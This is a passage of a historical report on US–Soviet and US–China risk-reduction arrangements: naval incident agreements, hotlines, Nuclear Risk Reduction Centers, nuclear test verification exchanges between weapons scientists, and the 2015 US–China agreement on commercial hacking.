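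Launches are easier to report, since each has a date, a starting point and a target area. At their Moscow summit in 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union extended the duty to give notice to all launches of long-range missiles from land or submarines (Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* reprints an official account). A warning can still fail to reach the right people within the government that receives it. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible attack, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase he would use to authorise a nuclear launch.

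### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s the American and Soviet navies followed each other's warships across the oceans and often tried to frighten them off. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS Walker, collided with two Soviet ships in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The United States had proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970.

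The navies handled the talks themselves and needed only two nine-day sessions, one in Moscow and one in Washington. William D. Smith, in *Incidents-at-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to naval staffs discussing practical matters away from political attention. Navy Secretary John Warner and Soviet navy chief Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, during the same Moscow summit at which Nixon and Kissinger were struggling with submarine numbers. The summit provided a deadline and a ceremony, and the leaders had no details of the naval agreement left to settle.

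The rules were modest:

- A ship watching another must stay at a safe distance and must not get in its way.
- Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at the bridge.
- Pilots must not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.
- Each side gives three to five days' notice, as a rule, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

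The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused, so captains had to judge what was safe. The agreement did not cover submerged submarines. In May 1973, after the first annual meeting, the two sides added a protocol that banned simulated attacks on each other's non-military ships.

The two navies send each other complaints through the naval attachés at their embassies, as the Federation of American Scientists explains. Suppose a Soviet destroyer cuts across the bow of an American carrier that is landing aircraft and cannot easily turn. The carrier's captain reports it with photographs and positions, and the attaché passes on the complaint. If the answer doesn't satisfy the Americans, they raise the case at the annual review, where officers who have handled ships at close quarters go through what each captain did. Nobody can impose a penalty, but an admiral who has had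 to defend a foolish manoeuvre in front of his peers may well speak to the captain about it afterwards.

The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The two sides postponed the 1985 review after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany and the Pentagon cut back the social events that normally went with the talks. They also met after Russia seized Crimea. In 2016, a year of several close encounters with Russian ships and aircraft, Admiral John Richardson said the US Navy used the meeting "to communicate that that type of behavior is just not helpful" (Stars and Stripes, 2016). The navies met again in Moscow in July 2018 and in Washington in July 2019 (U.S. Navy, *INCSEA 2019 Statement*). It is unclear whether the reviews have continued since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

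Serious incidents probably became less frequent after the 1972 agreement, but nobody can say how much of the fall was due to it. The figures usually repeated are more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year soon after 1972. These figures are weak evidence because they come from one of the two navies and can't be checked against a public list of cases. The agreement itself probably changed the counting, because it gave captains a reason to report things they would once have ignored. Incidents may also have fallen because relations were improving and the US Navy was shrinking after Vietnam.

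The Incidents at Sea Agreement does not stop a government that wants an incident. In April 2016 Russian aircraft repeatedly buzzed an American destroyer, the USS Donald Cook, in the Baltic. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, because Moscow said the American ships had no right to sail through its territorial waters. The navies could not settle that dispute because it was about law, not seamanship. Secretary of State James Baker and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze settled it in September 1989 with a joint statement on the rules of passage.

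### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. Each government controls its own centre, the American one in the State Department and the Russian one in the Ministry of Defence. Staff are on duty day and night and send notifications in standard formats, so that a missile launch or a change at a base is reported the same way every time, with little room for disputes over translation. The centres' representatives were to meet at least once a year.

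| | Who operates it | What it carries | Trigger | Tests and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Operators working for the two leaders | Written messages between leaders | A leader's decision | Hourly tests |
| Accidents Measures (1971) | The two governments, by hotline if urgent | Warnings of nuclear accidents and certain launches | A risk of nuclear war, or a planned launch | Consultation when needed |
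| Incidents at Sea (1972) | The two navies, through attachés | Complaints and notices of dangerous activity | An incident, or a planned action | Yearly navy meeting |
| Risk Reduction Centers (1987) | The State Department and the Soviet, later Russian, Defence Ministry | Standard notifications | Events that treaties list | Constant traffic and yearly meetings |

The centres also carried messages for later treaties, including the INF Treaty and New START. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use them for dangerous cyber incidents as well. The two governments found it fairly easy to add this subject to a channel already in daily use. President Barack Obama's administration used the centres this way in October 2016 to warn Russia against using hackers to disrupt the American election. Russia Matters counts this as a use of the hotline, but according to press reports at the time, the message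 went through the centres' cyber channel.

### What Washington and Beijing built

The oldest US–China military channel is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which the two defence ministries signed in January 1998. It resembles the Incidents at Sea Agreement but is weaker, since it set up meetings about safety at sea and contained no rules for captains or pilots. In 2008 the ministries added a defence telephone link, which officials normally use for calls arranged beforehand.

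In November 2014, when Obama met Xi in Beijing, the two countries' defence ministries concluded two memoranda. In one, they promised to notify each other of major military activities. The other sets rules of behaviour for ships that meet at sea. In 2015 the ministries extended these rules to aircraft and added a procedure for using the telephone link in a crisis. Both memoranda are political commitments. The rules of behaviour do not address the biggest disagreement, which is whether foreign forces may operate in a country's exclusive economic zone, the waters out to 200 nautical miles where it controls fishing and drilling.

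### The EP-3 collision, 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed without permission at a military airfield on Hainan, where Chinese troops detained its crew of 24.

The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew many senior Chinese officers. He and his staff called the Foreign Ministry and the military, but for about twelve hours no senior official would talk to them. By then both governments were publicly hardening their positions. China released the crew after eleven days, when Prueher delivered a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing.

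The MMCA had been in force for three years but did not help. The Americans had complained about dangerous interceptions in December 2000, and the Chinese wanted the surveillance flights to stop. The agreement did not require anyone to pick up a phone on the day of an accident, and the two militaries did not hold a special MMCA session on the collision until September.

Beijing may have stayed silent mostly out of confusion. The local command had to explain how it had lost an aircraft, and China's top leaders had to agree on a position before any diplomat could state one. If so, a better procedure might have saved some hours, but procedure was not the problem in the next two cases.

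### The eight channels and the balloon

On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China's Foreign Ministry announced eight countermeasures. It cancelled three military channels:

- talks between theatre commanders, who run operations in each region;
- the yearly defence policy talks;
- the MMCA meetings.

Beijing suspended five civilian channels, on returning illegal migrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and climate change. The telephone link was not on the list, although UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing suspended the hotline too. Whether it was suspended hardly mattered at the time, because Chinese defence leaders reportedly would not take calls from their American counterparts.

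On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Wei's ministry had a working line and knew who was calling and why, but it refused. It explained some days later that the United States, by attacking what Beijing called a civilian airship, had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

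Washington wanted the military channels more than Beijing did, so closing them was an easy way for Beijing to punish Washington without putting Chinese trade at risk. China similarly declined to continue the nuclear arms talks of November 2023 because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The United States has used the same tactic, breaking off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine.

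### A seat belt for a speeding driver

Chinese officials have a serious argument for their reluctance. Nearly all the dangerous encounters happen close to China, because that is where American aircraft and ships collect intelligence and challenge Chinese claims. An agreement that makes these missions safer also makes them easier to continue. Chinese officers have compared such an agreement to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. In June 2023, then defence minister Li Shangfu said the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from Chinese waters and airspace. The Chinese navy similarly objected to "close-in reconnaissance" and to operations "under the pretext of freedom of navigation" in its statement on the May 2026 MMCA talks (Global Times).

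The Americans reply that international law allows these activities more than 12 nautical miles from the coast, where territorial waters end, and that China's own navy now gathers intelligence off Hawaii and Guam. They also say that the flights will continue with or without a hotline, so a hotline would affect only the risk of a Chinese pilot dying during one.

The reply is convincing about risk, but it does not give Beijing a reason to accept the flights. Moscow had such a reason in 1972. Its navy sailed all over the world and spied on American forces as they spied on it, so both navies wanted rules that would let them continue. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* uses this contrast to argue against copying the 1972 agreement with China, which it considers an irresponsible power, and adds that the general rules against collisions at sea are enough. The contrast has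 weakened as the Chinese navy has grown and begun to operate far from home, but the two countries' forces still meet mainly near China's coast and seldom near America's.

### The military channels in late 2026

The channels reopened slowly after Biden and Xi met in Woodside. MMCA meetings resumed in April 2024, and Austin spoke to the new Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, the same month. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) reported that Dong declined to meet Austin that November, the first such breakdown in a year. Under Trump, the two militaries have held MMCA meetings twice a year, and they held their yearly defence policy talks in December 2025. In late summer 2026, the commander of US forces in the Pacific, Admiral Samuel Paparo, met General Yang Zhibin, whose command faces Taiwan, in the first meeting at that level in two years.

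The most recent MMCA session took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. American officers from the Pacific Fleet, the Air Force and the Coast Guard joined what their command called "operator-to-operator" discussions (UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*). The two sides reviewed a year of encounters under the 2014 rules and agreed on topics for 2027. The Soviet and American navies used to review their encounters in the same way.

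The crisis communication memorandum that the two governments promised in September has gone less well. A working group discussed crisis channels in Washington on 2 and 3 November, its fourth meeting according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026). This time the American side seems to be causing the delay. ABC Color's *Estados Unidos y China negocian un acuerdo para prevenir crisis militares* (2026) cites anonymous sources who say Beijing wants to finish the text, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover. One source said the same thing had happened before the September summit. Neither military had announced a signature by the end of the Shanghai talks.

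### Why a line can exist and go unused

One problem is that the person who answers may lack authority. China's defence minister does not command troops, who answer to the Central Military Commission under Xi. An officer who speaks to the Americans before the leadership has decided what happened takes a personal risk. A senior colonel represented China's military at the November working group. Experts cited by Kommersant consider the group too junior, and say that the existing channels suit a collision at sea but not a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons. The Washington–Moscow hotline avoided this problem because its operators only had to deliver a text. Direct calls between commanders might also help, but only if Beijing lets its commanders say something useful.

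Choosing the right official won't help if a government is deliberately not answering. It may refuse a call to show anger, or because answering would let the other side act first and then calm things down by telephone. China does answer when it is the one that is worried. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and January 2021 because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack, and Li took both calls.

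Routine messages make it harder for a government to use silence as a signal. The staff of a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center exchange notices all the time, so sending the next one takes no political decision, but stopping takes an order, and the other side will notice at once. Routine doesn't guarantee that exchanges will continue. Russia and the United States both eventually stopped sharing most of their New START data, though Russia promised to keep sending its launch notices. The US–China telephone link has no comparable routine use. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Biden's Asia policy, said in 2021 that on the few occasions when Americans had used the hotline to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

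## Exchanges between weapons scientists

American scientists have discussed nuclear weapons with Soviet colleagues since 1957 and with Chinese ones since the late 1970s. The first meetings were private. From 1987 the American and Soviet governments also sent specialists from their weapons laboratories, who tested a disputed verification method on a real explosion. Their results helped bring a stalled treaty into force, and the contacts they made later helped protect Russian nuclear material from theft. A similar programme with China ended in 1999 amid accusations of espionage.

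### Pugwash

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, to discuss the dangers of nuclear war. Americans and Soviets both attended, and the meeting grew into a long series of conferences. These were Track 2 talks, but Soviet scientists could not travel without official approval, so the Americans could assume that Moscow would hear what they said.

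In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. At a Pugwash conference in London that September, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that would record tremors in each country without foreign staff. Khrushchev accepted three of them in December and offered two or three inspections a year. The Americans never went below seven, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal. The scientists had given both governments a device to discuss, but had no influence over how many inspections either would accept.

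### The stations near Semipalatinsk

In July 1974, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty at a summit in Moscow. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. By 1986, the United States had still not ratified it. Reagan's officials said they could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough and suspected that some had exceeded the limit.

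Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985. That October one of his advisers, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that Moscow would let foreigners place seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, accepted the offer because it wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a complete test ban. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes the agreement that the group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed on 28 May 1986, which provided for three seismic stations around each country's main test site.

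American and Soviet scientists had the stations near Semipalatinsk running by the autumn, but both governments restricted the project. In July the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Moscow had not decided whether the Americans could record Soviet tests after the moratorium. Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who had negotiated the agreement, thought the Soviets might not want anyone to measure their explosions precisely. When testing resumed in February 1987, the team had to switch off its instruments during each test. The Los Angeles Times reported in October 1986 that American officials had refused to let the Soviet scientists visit the equipment sites in the United States because the scientists did not represent their government.

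The team instead set off three large chemical explosions and studied how well the local rock carried the seismic waves. The data were useful, but the political gain was probably larger. Moscow had let foreigners work near a nuclear test site under a private agreement, without conceding anything to Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *It's Encouraging* noted that Moscow's approval came shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification. The project may have helped bring about that agreement, although Gorbachev already wanted a test ban and had his own reasons for opening the site.

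### Two ways to measure an explosion

The argument over the 1974 treaty was partly an argument about geology. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield, Y, from its magnitude on distant seismometers, m, with a formula of the form

m = a + b log Y

In the formula relating seismic magnitude to the logarithm of yield, the slope b is about 0.75, and the constant a depends on the rock. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the older, colder rock under Semipalatinsk carries them well, so a Soviet test looked larger from a distance than an American test of the same yield. An analyst who set a too low by 0.2 would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would then look like a violation, at nearly 280 kilotons.

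The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, which measures an explosion from close by. Engineers drill a hole a few metres from the shaft that holds the weapon and lower a cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and recorders on the surface measure how quickly the intact part shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave through the rock, so engineers can calculate the yield from its speed. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, described CORRTEX as the American answer to the weaknesses of seismic measurements from a distance.

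CORRTEX also had drawbacks. Foreign engineers would have to work at a secret test site for weeks, and the cable could pick up electrical signals that carried information about the weapon's design. It worked only if the host announced the test and let the engineers in, so it could not detect secret tests. Verifying a complete ban would require seismometers, so supporters of a ban tended to favour seismology, while an administration that wanted to go on testing had reason to favour CORRTEX. Soviet officials argued that seismology was good enough.

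### The Joint Verification Experiment

Specialists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats with this dispute. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the two sides decided to settle it with an experiment in which both countries would measure one nuclear explosion at each country's test site. Reagan and Gorbachev approved the plan in December 1987, and their foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow the following year.

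The Americans exploded their weapon in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviets exploded theirs near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. At each site, the visitors and the hosts each measured the shock wave with their own cables, lowered into a hole near the weapon. Both countries also recorded the explosions on distant seismometers and exchanged data on some earlier tests. They could then compare a seismic estimate of an explosion's yield with a measurement taken beside it, which showed how much to correct the seismic formula for each site.

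On the day of the second test, the White House said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive and that Moscow should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). Nobody could have properly analysed that day's data yet. The visiting engineers had shown that they could use CORRTEX without learning how the weapon worked. But independent seismologists later showed that distant recordings of the Semipalatinsk test gave nearly the same yield as the instruments on site. Once analysts had corrected for the rock, this cheaper seismic method was much better than its critics had claimed.

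President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol to the treaty in June 1990, and another to a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. The first protocol let each side measure any test the other planned above 50 kilotons, using the shock-wave method on site, seismic stations inside the host's territory, or both. It also allowed equipment to block the revealing electrical signals. The US Senate approved both treaties by 98 votes to 0 that September, and they took effect in December, sixteen years after Nixon and Brezhnev had signed the first treaty.

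The two governments had little time to use the new system, because Moscow had carried out its last nuclear test that October. But unlike another round of talks, the experiment let American officials who distrusted Soviet claims about the rock look at measurements that their own engineers had made in Kazakhstan.

### Guarding Russia's nuclear material

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* traces later cooperation between the American and Russian laboratories to the people who met through this experiment. Their work became urgent after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, when many nuclear workers went unpaid and some plants did not know exactly how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium they had. The Soviet Union had protected this material mainly with guards, closed cities and fear of the police. In 1992 an engineer at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole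 about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months, taking so little at a time that the plant's accountants would have counted it as normal losses.

The directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories exchanged visits in 1992, and two years later their staffs began a joint programme of "material protection, control and accounting". They installed radiation detectors at factory gates and sensors on storerooms, and replaced paper ledgers with computer inventories. The United States paid for most of this. The laboratories could sign contracts with each other and often moved faster than officials, whose agreements had stalled over access to sensitive sites. Russia ended most of the cooperation at the end of 2014, after its seizure of Crimea ruined relations.

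### Information barriers

The scientists also worked on the harder problem of showing an inspector that a container holds a nuclear warhead without revealing how the warhead is built. In July 1989, American and Soviet scientists had tested a radiation detector on a cruise missile aboard a Soviet warship in the Black Sea. The detector found the warhead easily, but the details of the radiation also revealed something about the warhead's materials, and a better detector would reveal more.

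*Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* (MacArthur, 2002) describes a solution that Los Alamos helped develop. The two governments first agree on a few unclassified facts, called attributes, that should be true of the object. Detectors measure the object inside a sealed, shielded system, and a computer compares the readings with the agreed values. The inspector sees only a yes-or-no light, and everything between the detectors and that light is called the information barrier.

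In 2000, American scientists demonstrated such a system to a Russian delegation, using a classified plutonium component. One attribute it checked was symmetry, since the plutonium in a weapon has a regular shape and scrap usually doesn't. Eight banks of detectors surrounded the container. If the reading from any bank differed by more than 15 percent from the average of all eight, the object failed the test. The Russians could learn that the component was symmetrical but not its size or exact shape.

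The host worries that the machine will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged the light that shows the result. They can reduce both fears by building the machine together, testing it on harmless samples, and letting the inspector choose one of two identical machines to take home and dismantle. The agreed attributes can also be too easy to meet, because a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium might have several of them. Comparing each object with a known warhead is stricter, but it requires proof that the known warhead is real.

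Between 1996 and 2002, experts from the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency designed similar equipment under the Trilateral Initiative. No arms treaty has used this equipment. The idea might still suit an AI agreement, since inspectors would want to check a few facts about a model or data centre whose owner would refuse to show them everything.

### The US–China laboratory programme

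China had missed most of this history. Its weapons scientists had not taken part in the American–Soviet test ban talks, and it did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. But American laboratory staff visited nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities after 1979, as Yanliang Pan recounts in *The Foreign Service Journal*. They learned enough about the depth and geology of China's test tunnels to improve American estimates of Chinese yields. Those contacts ended in the late 1980s.

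In July 1994 the State Department asked the Energy Department to restart the exchanges, this time on arms control. The three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, wrote to invite the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The academy accepted in 1995, and China's civilian atomic energy institute also joined. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) reports that each side paid its own costs, unlike in the programme with Russia. At its peak the work occupied the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory.

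The US government controlled the programme closely. In 1995, officials from the State, Energy and Defense Departments, the arms control agency and the White House approved a short list of subjects: protecting and monitoring nuclear material, atmospheric science, and the technical side of a complete nuclear test ban. They later added export controls. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999) describes the security rules. Counterintelligence officers checked Chinese visitors and briefed Americans before and after each trip. American delegations travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke English even if they knew Chinese.

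These exchanges depended on approval from top leaders and on narrow subjects that each government had cleared in advance. The Soviet leadership had approved the private stations near Semipalatinsk, and Reagan and Gorbachev had approved the joint explosions. Without that approval, scientists who met foreign weapons designers risked their careers or worse. Because the subjects were narrow, scientists knew what they could discuss and security officers knew what to check. In 1996 the Americans proposed comparing seismic records of mining explosions in both countries. The Academy declined because the work was outside its responsibilities, and the institute that had run China's nuclear tests feared the data might reveal the yields of past tests.

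Some of the benefit went to officials who did not attend. At a workshop in August 1997, the Americans explained to Chinese weapons scientists how US laboratories help their government control nuclear exports. Eighteen of the Chinese scientists had travelled 28 hours from Mianyang, in Sichuan, to attend. Prindle quotes one Academy representative as saying afterwards that "the government has to listen to us". China issued new nuclear export rules that week, so the workshop cannot have caused them, but it gave the Academy an argument for a role in enforcing them.

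The main project, a demonstration of how to protect nuclear material, opened at the atomic energy institute outside Beijing on 21 July 1998, a few weeks after Clinton's summit in Beijing. The Chinese provided a vault, the nuclear material and instruments for measuring it. The Americans provided sensors, an entry and alarm computer, and accounting software. The scientists also wrote a guide to the subject in Chinese and English. Late that year they made plans to apply one of the techniques at a Chinese fuel plant and to work on seismic verification with the testing institute that had turned them down two years earlier.

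### The Cox Report

Meanwhile, Congress was investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. In October 1998, the House committee leading the inquiry, chaired by Representative Christopher Cox, extended it to spying at the weapons laboratories. The White House released some of the committee's conclusions in January 1999, and the public version of the full report came out in May. The committee concluded that China had stolen information on seven American warheads, including the W-88, the most advanced, and that Chinese scientists had used laboratory exchanges to draw out secrets.

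In one case the committee described, Chinese scientists on a laboratory exchange pressed an American for help with a weapons problem. He responded with an analogy rather than a direct answer, and immediately realized he had said too much. Another American physicist, Peter Lee, pleaded guilty in 1997 to passing classified information on a visit to China in 1985. The committee also complained that the government had never properly weighed the risks of exchanges against their benefits.

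American intelligence agencies agreed that the theft had occurred. They judged that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's weapons programme, according to their assessment, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*. But they could not determine how much China had obtained, or how much its programme owed to spying rather than to publications, scientific contacts and its own research. A senior official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that the agencies did not know whether China had acquired secret documents or had relied on careless remarks at conferences.

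The scientists objected mainly to blaming the exchanges for espionage. Johnston and colleagues found no evidence in the published report that the arms control programme had helped China's weapons designers, and complained that the committee had confused the programme with unrelated contacts in particle physics. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky faulted the committee for not trying to weigh losses against gains. John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, admitted that it had little time to examine the nuclear charges and that its record on them was much thinner than on satellites (Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*).

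The scientists have the stronger argument about the 1990s programme, though they were not neutral. Marco Di Capua, who wrote the chapter defending it, handled Chinese affairs at Livermore, and neither he nor his co-authors could rule out evidence in the classified text. The security officials were right that a conversation between experts can leak secrets even when everyone follows the rules. American visitors had come home from China's test site with useful intelligence.

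China was the first to withdraw. In February 1999 the testing institute said that the seismic work would have to wait for a better time. The Foreign Ministry's arms control chief, Sha Zukang, cancelled a visit to Sandia because a Chinese official's presence there would inflame feelings further. A quick revival became even less likely in May, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, by mistake according to Washington. The programme needed permission from the top and ended when it lost that permission, although participants said the work itself was going well.

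### The Beijing Center of Excellence

Cooperation resumed in the following decade, mainly on civilian nuclear material. At a 2010 nuclear security summit in Washington, President Hu Jintao promised to build a training centre near Beijing, and the next year the two governments agreed to develop it jointly. They held their first official talks on nuclear security in February 2016, according to China-US Focus, and opened the centre that March. China runs it, with some American equipment, and trains guards and technicians from across the region to detect intruders and stop smugglers. Zhang (2016) pointed out that the two countries had made progress in every area except the military one.

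In 2018 the Trump administration sharply restricted exports of civilian nuclear technology to China, citing theft and possible military use. Pan sees this as the point when rivalry replaced decades of US–China cooperation in the field. The centre still trains people, but Simon Thorpe of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) writes that the official channels on nuclear security are no longer working.

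Private experts have kept up some contact. NTI and two Chinese organisations held an unofficial dialogue at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026, one of several since 2018 (NTI, 2026). The participants discussed small reactors, wartime attacks on nuclear plants and the use of AI to guard nuclear material. According to Thorpe, they agreed that humans should stay involved wherever a nuclear facility uses AI, but their governments do not have to follow that advice.

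## The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own firms. They also agreed to create a ministerial dialogue and a hotline. Known Chinese intrusions fell by about 90 percent in the two years to mid-2016, but the fall had begun more than a year before the promise. The dialogue last met in October 2017, and in 2018 the US government accused China of breaking the agreement. Obama and Xi had not agreed on a way to check whether either government was stealing trade secrets, whereas the test ban negotiators had ended up with measurements that both sides had made.

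### How Washington obtained the promise

Obama raised the thefts with Xi at their first summit, in California in June 2013. A few months earlier, the security company Mandiant had traced years of corporate break-ins to a unit of the Chinese military. But Edward Snowden had just begun to leak documents about American hacking, so Beijing could easily reply that the United States hacked too.

Washington then turned to punishment. In May 2014 a grand jury indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking six American victims in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, these were the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. China was never likely to hand the officers over. China denied the charges and suspended a cyber working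 group that the two governments had set up the year before.

Sanctions were a more serious threat because they could hurt the companies that received the stolen secrets. Obama signed an order in April 2015 that allowed him to impose them. Glaser and Vitello (2016) describe what followed in *Xi's First State Visit to US*. On 30 August, less than a month before Xi was due in Washington, the Washington Post reported that the White House was drawing up a list of Chinese state companies and individuals to sanction. Officials had leaked the plan at that point to force Beijing to act. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, was in Beijing around the same time and apparently warned that the hacking issue would spoil the visit.

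Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Politburo member in charge of the police and courts, to Washington from 9 to 12 September. Meng met Rice, as well as the FBI director and the Secretary of Homeland Security. Fortune (2015) reported that one meeting lasted all night. The two sides agreed on enough for Xi's visit to go ahead, and the White House held back the sanctions.

Gerard Smith had complained in 1972 that a summit deadline puts more pressure on the visitor than on the host, and in 2015 the visitor was Xi. The deadline worked only once, because after Xi went home Washington still had the sanctions order but no longer had a state visit it could disrupt. Obama said at the two presidents' news conference that the question now was "are words followed by actions?" He never used the order against a Chinese company.

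### What the text covered

The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) records the two governments' agreement that neither would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies or industries an edge over competitors. The ban expressly covered trade secrets and other private business data.

To show that China had broken this promise, the United States would have had to establish three things:

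- Someone stole business information by hacking.
- The Chinese government did it, or knowingly supported whoever did.
- The purpose was to help companies compete.

The third is the hardest. Suppose hackers working for Chinese intelligence copy the design of an American jet engine. If the design goes to an air force laboratory, the theft is ordinary military espionage, which the agreement allows. If it goes to a state company that builds airliners, the theft breaks the agreement. The break-in looks the same in both cases, and the American company can't see where the file went. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) points out that much of what Chinese groups steal, such as navigation technology, could serve either purpose.

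The second condition also leaves room for argument, since "knowingly" excuses a government that did not know. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of each of 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted this. China has a large market of private contractors who hack for the state, and some of them may also hack for themselves. (An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network raises a similar doubt about who ordered it.)

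The agreement did not cover spying for national security. The United States does a great deal of such spying and so did not want to ban it. In June 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed the theft of its files on government employees, including those with security clearances, and American officials blamed China. A foreign intelligence service would want such files, but they have no obvious commercial use, so the September promise would not have prohibited the theft.

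Glaser and Vitello also list a promise not to attack each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The White House text contains no such promise. It only welcomes a UN expert group's report that includes that rule among several others.

Xi conceded more than the agreement's narrow wording suggests. Washington had long argued that stealing for companies was different from stealing for security. Beijing had not accepted that distinction before, and some Chinese analysts privately criticised Xi for accepting it. That November the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, adopted the same principle. But Xi also said that his government did not steal commercial secrets in any form, so his promise did not require Chinese officials to declare a past programme or close any units.

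### The dialogue and the hotline

The two presidents agreed that the dialogue would first meet by the end of 2015 and then twice a year.

| Meeting | Hotline | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Officials agree to work out its scope and procedures | Guidelines for requests for help; network experts meet two days later |
| June 2016 | They agree on a work plan and a test before September | Review of a joint exercise held in April; plans for an expert seminar in August |
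| December 2016 | They welcome its launch | Plans to exchange malware samples and malicious internet addresses |
| October 2017, under a new name | They promise to keep using it | Cybercrime shares the agenda with migrants, drugs and fugitives |

Officials took more than a year to open the hotline, and its purpose was modest. It was meant for hacking cases, not military crises. If one side asked for help with a case and got no useful answer, it could take the matter to more senior officials, up to ministers.

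The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security led the American side, and Guo Shengkun, the minister of public security, led the Chinese side. The Diplomat (2016) reported that both Americans missed the June 2016 session in Beijing after a mass shooting in Orlando, and an under secretary took their place. Their staffs still made progress, and by December they were using a joint status report to follow individual cases and had decided that their network experts should meet regularly. These experts had practical things to exchange, such as samples of malicious software, which are useful to defenders in either country.

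But the dialogue was designed for police work. It was supposed to review "the timeliness and quality of responses to requests for information" that each government sent the other. It had no procedure for deciding whether a government had stolen something itself. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) lists seven Chinese bodies at the first session, including the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The list does not include the Chinese military, although the five hackers indicted in 2014 were all military officers.

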